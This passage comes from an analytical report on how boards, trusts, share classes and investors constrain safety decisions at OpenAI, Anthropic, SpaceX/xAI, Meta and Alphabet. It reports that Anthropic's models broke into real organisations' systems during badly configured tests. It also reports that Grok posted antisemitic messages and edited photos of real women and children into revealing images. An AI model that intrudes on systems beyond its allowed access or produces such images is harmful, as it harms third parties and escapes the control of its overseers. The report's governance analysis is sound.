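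Those who think the committee did not bind OpenAI can explain the same events without it. The Preparedness Framework already called for OpenAI to stop developing a model that reached the Critical level. The breach, the investigations and the planned listing gave managers their own strong reasons to be careful. Anthropic's executives also called for a slowdown in September, and Altman endorsed the idea. The committee is not known to have prevented any of the failures that preceded the breach, and the company released a model with a Critical rating before it had updated its framework. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not reflect his view of the committee, but it gives little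 reason to think that the Foundation closely supervises the company's safety work.

These critics would need to show that the two delays were trivial or that managers had already planned them. They would also need evidence that the committee approved Astra without demanding any change, and that it either knew about the warning signs in June and did nothing or had never asked to hear about such events.

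Based on public evidence, the committee probably delayed at least two releases before May 2026. The pauses after July look more like management decisions that the committee heard about or endorsed, although the public record would look the same if the committee had privately asked for them. No major investor is known to have opposed the delays or the pauses.

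## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and non-voting investors

Anthropic limits its investors' influence mainly through the kinds of shares it gives them. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no general vote, although each company's stake is worth more than $100 billion according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors, and seven founders hold just over half of the votes on all other shareholder decisions.

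Anthropic made the details public in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, describes five classes of shares. Classes T and F consist of a single share each.

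| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of a general vote in total |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most of the directors; no general vote |
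| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven founders | No | 50.1 percent of a general vote, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and Founder LLC can decide who gets the other three. As long as the founders agree among themselves, investors cannot put anyone on the board against the founders' wishes, however many shares they buy.

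Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but it can sell them to a buyer who could then vote. While Class F exists, such a sale only divides the same 49.9 percent of the vote among more shareholders.

Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before the plan to give the founders a majority, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company asked its shareholders to approve the change in September 2026. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) compares it to the founders' control of the software company Palantir. In a draft quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic argued that the seven founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Existing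 shareholders also had a financial reason to accept, because a listing would let them sell their shares easily.

### Why the public loses every general vote

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share adjusts so that it always equals 50.1 percent of the total. If Class A holders have 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share has 1,000 × 0.501 / 0.499, or about 1,004. A proposal that the founders support would therefore pass by 1,004 votes to 1,000 even if every Class A holder opposed it. Selling more Class A shares doesn't remove the founders' majority, because their votes increase proportionally.

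The public has less than 49.9 percent of the vote because the founders also own Class A shares. After the offering, each founder had about 1.6 percent of all votes through these shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the seven founders together had about 11 percent. If they all vote the same way, they have roughly 61 percent in total and everyone else has 39. The 980 million shares sold in the offering are only about 13 percent of Class A, or 6 to 7 percent of a general vote.

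Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The other three would lose even if every outside shareholder joined them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, need two more founders to form a majority.

Outside shareholders gain influence when the founders cannot agree. If three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the majority of Class A decides. Even then, the founders would own more than a fifth of the Class A shares.

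Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that a founder could give away 98 percent of his shares and keep his say over the controlling vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent, so they could control the company while keeping only a small financial interest in it. That weakens one motive to rush a release, but they would also lose less money than other shareholders if they ran the company badly.

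If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so investors could replace only some of those directors each year. Investors would gain much more influence over general votes, but they still could not take over the board because the trust would keep its right to elect the majority.

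### How the trust got its directors

Anthropic created Class T stock in 2023. It describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees and tries to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Legally, it is a purpose trust, so the trustees pursue a stated aim instead of managing money for named beneficiaries. Anthropic picked the first five trustees, but the trustees elect their own successors.

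The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising goals. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which Anthropic's outside counsel helped to write, says the trustees also receive advance notice of some board actions that could materially affect the business. It is unclear whether releasing a model counts as such an action.

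The trust was slow to use its right to choose directors. It chose its first, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026 and, by one outside count, gave the trust's directors a four-to-three majority. That majority lasted about five weeks, until Kreps left the board in May. By the same count, three of the six remaining directors were the trust's choices, although outsiders had trouble identifying the third.

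The trust very probably had the right to choose a majority of the board well before it did so. Fundraising could bring forward the date when that right took effect, and Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the year before mid-2024, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The trustees may have struggled to find good candidates without conflicts of interest, or they may have felt no urgency because they trusted the founders. In either case, directors whom the trust had not chosen held at least half of the board's votes for longer than the 2023 design required.

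The trust also had trouble keeping its seats filled. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a government job, more than two years before he joined OpenAI's safety committee. The trust then had three members until Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in mid-2025. In early 2026 Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's highest court, had become a trustee, but Lichtenberg's October list of four trustees did not include him. The four were Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. One seat was empty, and only Shah remained from the original five.

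The four trustees are experienced and have little reason to fear Amazon or Google. But the prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should be expert, and none of the four has made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The lack of safety expertise matters if managers give the trustees a technical argument that a model is safe. Christiano could have checked such an argument himself, while the current trustees would depend more on advisers or Anthropic's own staff.

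### Who can overrule the trust

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, Time reported in 2024. By then, some outsiders had the opposite concern, that the trust might be powerless.

Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, but not how large that majority had to be. Critics also did not know who held the votes. They worried that an investor might buy enough shares to reach the threshold, replace the cautious managers and profit when the share price rose. Some also worried that Amazon and Google might already own enough shares to decide such a vote. The trust agreement was private, and it apparently let shareholders who had held enough stock for long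 enough enforce it against the trustees. Critics could not tell whether this was a minor legal safeguard or a second way to weaken the trust.

Some of these questions can be answered from later documents. Until November 2025, one route to changing the trust's rules required 75 percent of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an online reference work that relies partly on automated checks. The trust's own shares and non-voting preferred shares did not count towards the total. Another route involved separate majorities of the founders and of the preferred shareholders. Since Amazon and Google held non-voting shares, neither could have helped to reach the 75 percent. The fear that these two companies could vote to abolish the trust was therefore mostly mistaken, but the critics were right that people other than the trustees could change its powers.

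The listing changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can do so if the employees agree, which would mean that the founders' 50.1 percent is not enough on its own. The share classes make this plausible. Founder LLC has a majority of general votes, so no ordinary shareholder resolution can pass against it. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Class E gives employees a vote on certain protections in the company's structure. Class T also has its own conditions for amendment.

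Employees are a check on investors. Class E shares carry no claim on profits and go only to staff, so a hedge fund cannot gain a say in that vote by buying shares. Employees would be a much weaker check on the founders, whom they chose to work for and see every week. Many also own shares whose value could fall in a public dispute. OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees may be more willing to side with the trust on a question of safety, because many joined out of concern about AI risk, but probably only if they believed the founders had abandoned the company's purpose.

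The requirement still has some value because it slows changes to the rules. A vote of shareholders and employees at a listed company takes preparation and attracts attention, while the trustees can elect or remove directors on their own. The trust's directors could therefore probably act before the founders changed the rules. The founders would also have to explain publicly why they wanted to weaken a body they created to oversee the company.

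The Class T share could also disappear or pass to someone else. KSL reports that the prospectus would still require directors to follow the provisions about Anthropic's public purpose if this happened. That would be much weaker protection than the trust, since directors can easily interpret so broad a purpose in investors' favour.

### Who decides about safety

The trustees cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. The prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI. They cannot dismiss Dario Amodei either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To remove him, they would have to elect directors willing to do it, and if the other three directors supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to agree.

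Most safety decisions follow Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and an employee called the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and shared their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The trustees therefore had a right to learn about and comment on important decisions, but they did not make them.

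In February 2026 a new version of the policy dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic no longer promised to stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One might want an independent trust for this kind of change, since the old pledge would have cost investors and founders the most when competition was fiercest.

The trustees had a right to be consulted, so they could object to the new version but not block it. They could have had more influence through the board, but by the outside count, the trust's directors became a majority only in April, seven weeks after the new policy took effect. If the trustees had used their right to appoint directors sooner, their appointees could have decided the question, though they might well have approved the change anyway. A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic paused alone,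 less careful competitors might take the lead and the world would be no safer. Evidence that the trust influenced the outcome would have to come from the drafts, for example a condition that the trustees asked for and management had opposed.

The pauses in the summer of 2026 are easier to explain without the trust's influence. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during badly configured tests, it halted outside tests of their hacking ability and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Formally, managers decide on such pauses under the board's supervision, and trustees can only advise. Managers also had strong reasons of their own to stop, because they had just admitted to security failures, OpenAI was under investigation for a similar one, and Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public.

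Anthropic's board now also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience may be relevant, because drug companies regularly have to delay products that might be unsafe, and regulators can refuse to approve them. But the committee has only two members, and both have other careers. It would be stronger if it had its own technical staff and if releases required its approval.

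The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors do. Hastings has 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Financial Express also reports that Liddell planned to buy $3 million worth. These sums are small for Hastings, and the fund's profits would go to charity. Even so, the directors who can vote on a delay would lose money if it hurt the share price, and the trustees have no vote on it.

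Founders can also influence who becomes a director. As a controlled company, Anthropic is allowed to put executives on the committee that looks for board candidates, and it has appointed its president, Daniela Amodei. She cannot force the trust to accept a candidate, but part-time trustees looking for a suitable director may well prefer someone she has already met and recommended.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make sure its systems are safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as promising less. In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The two are consistent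 if Amodei meant delays to particular models and the prospectus concerns the company's overall pace. If they conflict, the trust's directors are the only people inside the company with the formal power to hold him to his promise.

### Amazon, Google and the computing bills

Amazon and Google have little formal power at Anthropic. Their shares carry no votes in board elections, and the founders and the trust together choose the whole board. The two companies' main leverage is that Anthropic needs their computing power.

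The amended prospectus of 2 November lists $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that Anthropic expected to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts. The contracts include up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, which also lists Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Broadcom among the suppliers.

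These bills put pressure on release decisions even if no investor complains. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of the total within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. If revenue stopped growing, sales would not cover the company's computing bills, even before salaries and other costs. A safety committee that wanted to hold back an important model for six months would have to explain where the money would come from.

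Anthropic could still afford a delay of that length. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79 billion from the public offering, and a private sale of shares to a group of technology companies brought in another $26 billion. Together, these sums would cover more than three years of payments at the current rate. The problem would become serious if a pause lasted for years or if the payments rose steeply, as they must for Anthropic to spend the full $895 billion.

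Some of the investors' money also came with conditions. Google reportedly committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, of which $30 billion depended on performance targets. If these targets measure sales or growth, Anthropic could lose the next payment by delaying a model. Amazon still had $15 billion to provide under a funding agreement that expires 30 months after a listing or similar event, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Before the offering, such sums could have given either company considerable influence, but they matter less now that Anthropic has raised more than $100 billion from other sources.

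Anthropic also depends on two of its investors, Amazon and Google, to sell Claude to their cloud customers. Two of the three partnerships that FTC staff studied were Anthropic's, so it may be the developer that had to keep the models on its investor's cloud on par with those on its own service. That requirement would make it harder to try a model cautiously on its own service first.

Britain's CMA examined Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic in 2024. In September it found that it had no power to review Amazon's, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small, so it did not decide how much influence Amazon had. In November it concluded that Google had not gained even material influence over Anthropic, though Microsoft did have such influence over OpenAI. OpenAI had long relied on Microsoft's computers, while Anthropic could choose between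 two large investors who compete with each other. Anthropic has since added more suppliers. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power on Microsoft's cloud, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

The CMA's finding about Google is reasonable evidence for 2024 but weak evidence for today, because Google's stake and contracts are now many times larger. However, Google and Amazon would hurt themselves if they punished Anthropic. Amazon raised the book value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, and it would lose much of that gain if Anthropic could not train its models. Investors also do not all want the same launch dates, since Google sells models that compete with Claude and might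 gain customers when Anthropic delays a release.

### Whether the design constrains investors, founders or both

The design constrains investors much more than founders. Investors who want a faster release cannot elect a director, pass a resolution against the founders or buy a majority of the votes. They could sell their shares or sue, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and warned buyers that its decisions might conflict even with their long-term financial interests. Investors who bought after that warning would have trouble arguing that a cautious decision deceived them. Computing bills and the share price would still put economic pressure on the company, whatever its share structure.

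The founders face a narrower limit. They no longer choose the trustees, and they hold only a minority of the board's seats if the trust fills all of its own. Four directors voting together could dismiss Amodei or refuse to approve a weaker safety policy. But the founders run the company, supply most of the information that directors see, and can change the trust's powers if the employees support them. Before 2026 they also risked losing a shareholder vote. The listing removed that risk, which helps safety if the founders are more cautious than their investors, but harms it if the founders want to move too quickly.

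Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School studied companies that let guardians of a mission override investors. Fortune (2026) reports that only three companies have ever tried this: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At Ben & Jerry's, it ended in a bitter fight with the ice cream maker's parent company, Unilever, which Ben & Jerry's accuses of dismissing its chief executive over political activism. At OpenAI, the directors lost to Altman, his staff and Microsoft within five days. Three cases are far too few for a general rule, but in these two the guardians had formal rights while their opponents controlled the people or the money.

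Amazon and Google would find it harder to pressure Anthropic's board than Microsoft found it to pressure OpenAI's in 2023, because Anthropic has many suppliers and a great deal of cash. Anthropic's founders, however, could overturn a dismissal more easily than Altman did. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, he and the other six founders would still control general votes, and employees would soon have to decide whom to follow. The trust has not faced such a dispute in public, so its power over the founders remains mostly untested.

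## SpaceX and xAI: committees under a controlling shareholder

Elon Musk alone can outvote the other shareholders of SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. He is also SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and he can dismiss the directors who oversee him. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, can outvote its other shareholders only if at least four of the seven agree.

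### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its public purpose. The public probably lost little protection, since only shareholders could normally have enforced the directors' duty to balance profit against public benefit, and Musk controlled xAI. But a director who wanted an expensive safeguard could no longer cite the company's legal public purpose to support it.

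xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus, classes both purchases as deals between companies under common control. Musk was on both sides each time. SpaceX had also considered merging with Tesla, his electric car company, before it settled on xAI, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IBTimes Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026). In June SpaceX offered about 556 million shares to the public at $135 each, as it confirmed in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). That comes to $75 billion.

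### Musk's votes and the board he chooses

SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk owns about 11 percent of Class A and about 92 percent of Class B, which gave him about 82 percent of all votes after the listing. His stake is about 40 percent of the company's value, excluding 1.3 billion shares he has not yet earned. He earns those only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and meets other goals, such as a colony of a million people on Mars, but he can already vote them, and they carry about a fifth of all votes.

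Class B holders elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight seats described in the prospectus. All shareholders together elect the other three, so Musk decides those as well. He can also replace any director by written consent, without a meeting. Only a vote of Class B holders can remove him from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), a group of fund overseers objected that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to lose his job.

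The board classed five of the eight directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules. All five have a connection to Musk, to SpaceX or to a competitor:

- Ira Ehrenpreis is also a director of Tesla.
- Steve Jurvetson was a director of Tesla from 2009 to 2020.
- Luke Nosek co-founded PayPal, as Musk did, and later sat on the board of the AI developer DeepMind before Google bought it.
- Randy Glein's venture capital firm, DFJ Growth, is an investor in SpaceX, and he attended its board meetings as an observer from 2009.
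- Donald Harrison is an executive at Google, which invests in SpaceX and competes with xAI.

Antonio Gracias is not listed as an independent director. His investment firm leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth about $20 billion in total.

In *Public Company, Private Control*, Epstein (2026) argues that the more control a founder has, the more important it is for the board to show independence in practice. That is reasonable advice, but the directors who would have to follow it depend on Musk for their seats.

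### No committee for AI safety

SpaceX planned to have two standing committees once it was listed, and neither committee's stated duties include AI safety. Glein and Jurvetson were to be the first members of the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, the outside auditors and legal compliance. It also reviews deals between SpaceX and its directors or large shareholders. Ehrenpreis, Gracias and Nosek were to form the committee that handles pay and board nominations. Because SpaceX is a controlled company, Gracias can serve on that committee without being independent.

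Legal compliance is part of the audit committee's job, so it could look into Grok if the chatbot broke the law. That duty would not cover a dangerous model that broke no law. The board keeps general oversight of risk and can give either committee more tasks or create a new committee. For now, SpaceX assigns the assessment and management of risks mainly to its managers, whom Musk leads. The company also promotes its speed to investors, saying that it has developed frontier models "at a far faster rate of innovation than others".

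### The committees on a merger with Tesla

SpaceX does have a committee with real power to refuse, but its remit is a possible merger with Tesla. On 20 October 2026 Musk, who is chief executive of both companies and owns about a fifth of Tesla, told investors that each had formed a special committee to consider the merger. Singh, in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*, lists the five members, whose names the Financial Times had reported. The table adds details from SpaceX's prospectus and from The Irish Times' *Tesla board explores new pay deal for Elon Musk* (2025).

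| Member | Negotiates for | Connection to Musk or his companies |
|---|---|---|
| Roelof Botha | SpaceX | Joined PayPal in 2000 and became its finance chief |
| Randy Glein | SpaceX | Board observer from 2009, director since February 2026 |
| Robyn Denholm | Tesla | Director since 2014 and chair since 2018; served on the 2025 committee on Musk's pay |
| Kathleen Wilson-Thompson | Tesla | Director since 2018; reviewed Musk's pay alone in 2024 and again with Denholm in 2025 |
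| Jack Hartung | Tesla | Director since June 2025; previously an executive at the restaurant chain Chipotle |

All five have long-standing ties to Musk, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval. That description fits the first four much better than Hartung, who had been on Tesla's board for little more than a year. The rest of Tesla's directors had to stay out because they were too close to Musk. They include his brother, but also Joe Gebbia and James Murdoch, whom IBTimes Australia lists as independent directors. A director can evidently meet the stock exchange's standard of independence and still be too close to Musk to negotiate with his other company.

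Tesla's committee has a bad precedent. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Musk's 2018 pay award, potentially worth $56 billion, and wrote that the directors had acted "like supine servants of an overweening master". Wilson-Thompson then reviewed the award as a committee of one and found its size appropriate. Delaware's supreme court later restored the award, so her conclusion was not necessarily a failure of independence, but it does not show that she would refuse Musk something he wants.

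Both committees have hired advisers. Evercore and two Dechert lawyers, who had already advised its committee on Musk's pay, work for Tesla's side. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs advise SpaceX's side. Both banks helped lead SpaceX's share offering in June, so they have reason to want its future business, and Musk has a large say in who gets it.

### What the committees can refuse

Either committee can reject the merger, hold out for better terms, or recommend a smaller deal, such as a licence, a joint venture or a supply agreement. If they agree on a merger, it needs approval from both boards and from holders of more than half of all Tesla's shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it.

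IBTimes UK's *Musk Says Tesla and SpaceX Have Merger Committees* points out that the merger vote does not require a majority of the shareholders unconnected to Musk. If his 20 percent of Tesla counts, he needs another 30 percent, or three in every eight of the remaining shares. Small private investors own roughly 20 percent of Tesla, and many of them are enthusiastic about him.

On SpaceX's side, Musk can block a deal because certain mergers need a separate Class B vote. He cannot order Botha and Glein to accept a deal, but he has the votes to remove them from the board. Removing them during the talks would be embarrassing and invite lawsuits, which probably protects them more than the company's own rules do.

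Both companies are incorporated in Texas, where such lawsuits are hard to win. SpaceX describes several obstacles in its prospectus:

- The law presumes that directors of a listed company acted in good faith and on an informed basis.
- Shareholders who sue must rebut that presumption and also prove that a breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.
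- The same test applies to a deal in which a director or officer has a personal interest.
- Only shareholders with at least 3 percent of SpaceX can sue on its behalf. At early December prices, that is a holding of about $52 billion.
- Shareholders give up jury trials, and they can bring a class action only if the company agrees.

Delaware judges can require a controlling shareholder to justify a deal's price. Under the Texas test, investors must prove more than an unfair price to win, so a committee that negotiates badly but honestly faces little legal risk. Musk said in November that he could not force SpaceX's shareholders into a harmful merger because they would sue him. Shareholders could sue, but few own enough shares to do so on the company's behalf.

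One person close to the talks told the Financial Times that Tesla's directors are extremely careful because they expect to be sued and to see every message made public. The same person described the mood at SpaceX as closer to a cult of Musk. Tesla has faced years of litigation over Musk's pay and its 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar company in which he had a stake. A judge ruled for Musk on SolarCity but criticised his part in the negotiations and his close ties to the board.

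### What one dollar is worth to Musk

The committees are discussing a deal in which Tesla's shareholders would exchange their shares for new SpaceX shares. The exchange ratio is the number of SpaceX shares they would get for each Tesla share. A lower ratio shifts value from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's.

Suppose the ratio falls just enough to shift one dollar. Musk owns about 40 percent of SpaceX and 20 percent of Tesla, so he gains 40 cents on one side and loses 20 cents on the other:

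0.40 × $1 − 0.20 × $1 = $0.20

Musk gains 20 cents for every dollar that Tesla's shareholders lose to SpaceX, or 26 cents counting the SpaceX shares he has not yet earned. An investor with 1 percent of each company would gain nothing.

Analysts quoted in RTTNews' *Tesla-SpaceX Merger To Boost Musk's AI, Robotics Ambitions* (2026) thought SpaceX might have to pay about 25 percent more than Tesla's market price. If SpaceX is worth $2 trillion, Tesla is worth $1.5 trillion, and the merger itself creates no value, that premium would raise Tesla shareholders' stake in the merged company from about 43 percent to about 48 percent, a gain of roughly $194 billion. Musk would gain $39 billion of that as a Tesla shareholder but lose $77 billion as a SpaceX shareholder, leaving him about $39 billion worse off.

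A generous price for Tesla would cost Musk money but barely reduce his control. If SpaceX pays with one-vote shares and keeps its present structure, he would hold about 74 percent of the votes in the merged company without a premium and 72 percent with it. He has only a fifth of Tesla's votes today. The premium would also make Tesla's shareholders more likely to approve the deal, so he might well accept it. In early 2024 he threatened to leave Tesla unless it gave him more control.

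### Whether Musk is really outside the talks

According to the Financial Times report, the committees may ask senior managers for information, but Musk may not negotiate, and the limits on him are much stricter on Tesla's side. On the October call, he complained of "an odd kabuki dance where two groups of people are talking" while he could not join in.

Some insiders doubt that this keeps Musk out. One told the Financial Times that it would be naive to think anyone could conceive, negotiate and complete the deal without him. Another expected him to decide quickly who would get the top jobs once the committees had agreed on the money. Musk has also publicly called the merger "a good idea", so all five negotiators know what he wants without speaking to him.

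Others involved in the talks report real disagreement, and one said the directors could not let Musk push his own solution through. Both accounts are plausible. Musk may leave the price to the committees, because a fight over it could end in court, while everyone assumes that some merger will happen. Rejecting the merger would show more independence than bargaining hard over the price.

By 4 December they had done neither in public. At Tesla's annual meeting the day before, Denholm said the two sides were making progress but had not reached agreement, as *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reported. Shareholders re-elected her although two firms that advise investors on votes had recommended against her. The negotiators hoped to settle terms before Christmas, according to The News International's *Tesla and SpaceX reportedly prepare for merger announcement ahead of Christmas*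 (2026).

According to *Tesla und SpaceX* (2026), an article on a German investor site, Tesla's share price had risen about 15 percent since October and SpaceX's had fallen about 6 percent, so one Tesla share was worth 3.11 SpaceX shares. The shift suggests investors expected Tesla's committee to get a good price, though other news also affects both shares.

### Who set the limits on Grok

The special committees protect shareholders, and nobody at SpaceX is known to have similar power over model releases. xAI's handling of Grok before the takeover gives some idea of how it made release decisions. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and Musk presented the next version, Grok 4, the following day.

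A more serious test came around the turn of the year, when users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or nearly undressed. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, but Grok would still make such pictures for them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his on 14 January. The same day, X said Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

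The timing suggests that government pressure was the main cause. X's engineers may have needed two weeks to build a filter, but that does not explain why the company first put the feature behind a paywall. Public anger also contributed by helping to bring in regulators. Pressure from paying customers is a less likely cause, because X first responded by reserving the feature for them. There is no public sign that xAI's directors demanded either change. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. CNN reported, citing a person familiar with xAI, that he had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok that he considered excessive.

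Regulators could act within days in this scandal because the product was already in use and anyone on X could see the harm. They would have much more trouble with a model whose dangerous abilities only xAI's own staff had measured, and a safety committee would be most useful in that case.

### The case for a patient controller

A controlling founder can also make safety easier. Musk could delay Grok for a year without being removed, while a chief executive with scattered shareholders may lose his job for delaying a profitable model that long. Musk would also bear about 40 percent of any fall in SpaceX's value, which gives him a strong financial reason to avoid a disaster. And he can act without first convincing a majority of directors or investors.

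Musk has accepted large costs for distant goals before. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). It also has income that does not depend on Grok, including a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX could probably afford a long release delay better than most developers. Texas law would protect directors who approved such a delay just as well as it protects those who approve a hasty launch.

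But these losses paid for faster growth, and a controller who tolerates them will not necessarily tolerate a delay for safety. Musk's share awards give him a reason to avoid delays, since they depend partly on SpaceX's market value rising as high as $7.5 trillion, and safety is not among the conditions SpaceX lists. The argument would be much more convincing if Musk had held back a finished Grok model at real cost and without government pressure, but no such case is publicly known. If he decided to release a model that his own staff considered dangerous, SpaceX's directors could vote against him, but he could replace them the same day.

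## Meta and Google DeepMind: laboratories inside founder-controlled companies

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta develops its models in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with ten votes each and can outvote all other shareholders, as Musk can at SpaceX. DeepMind does not need to raise money from outside investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, because Alphabet made a profit of $132 billion in 2025. An independent committee at either company would mainly have to limit the founders' influence.

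### How many votes the founders have

In April 2026 Larry Page had 27.4 percent of Alphabet's votes and Sergey Brin had 25.3 percent, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they have a 52.7 percent majority, but if they disagreed, other shareholders would decide the vote. Both are directors, while Sundar Pichai runs the company. Alphabet pays its employees in non-voting shares, so issuing more of these shares doesn't weaken the founders' control.

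Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive. He has 3,418.9 million votes, by a count from Meta's proxy statement in *Meta AGM Results*. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the number of shares represented at the annual meeting in May, which carried 92.19 percent of all votes. His share follows from these figures:

All votes: (1,758.0 million + 10 × 342.3 million) ÷ 0.9219 ≈ 5,620 million

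Zuckerberg's share: 3,418.9 million ÷ 5,620 million ≈ 61 percent

Independent directors fill seven of the ten seats on Alphabet's board and, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting*, eleven of the twelve on Meta's. The founders' votes decide who sits on both boards, even though the boards look more independent than SpaceX's. One of Alphabet's independent directors, John Doerr, has long-standing ties to the company. He joined the board in 1999, and his investment firm's funds recently put about $120 million into Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company.

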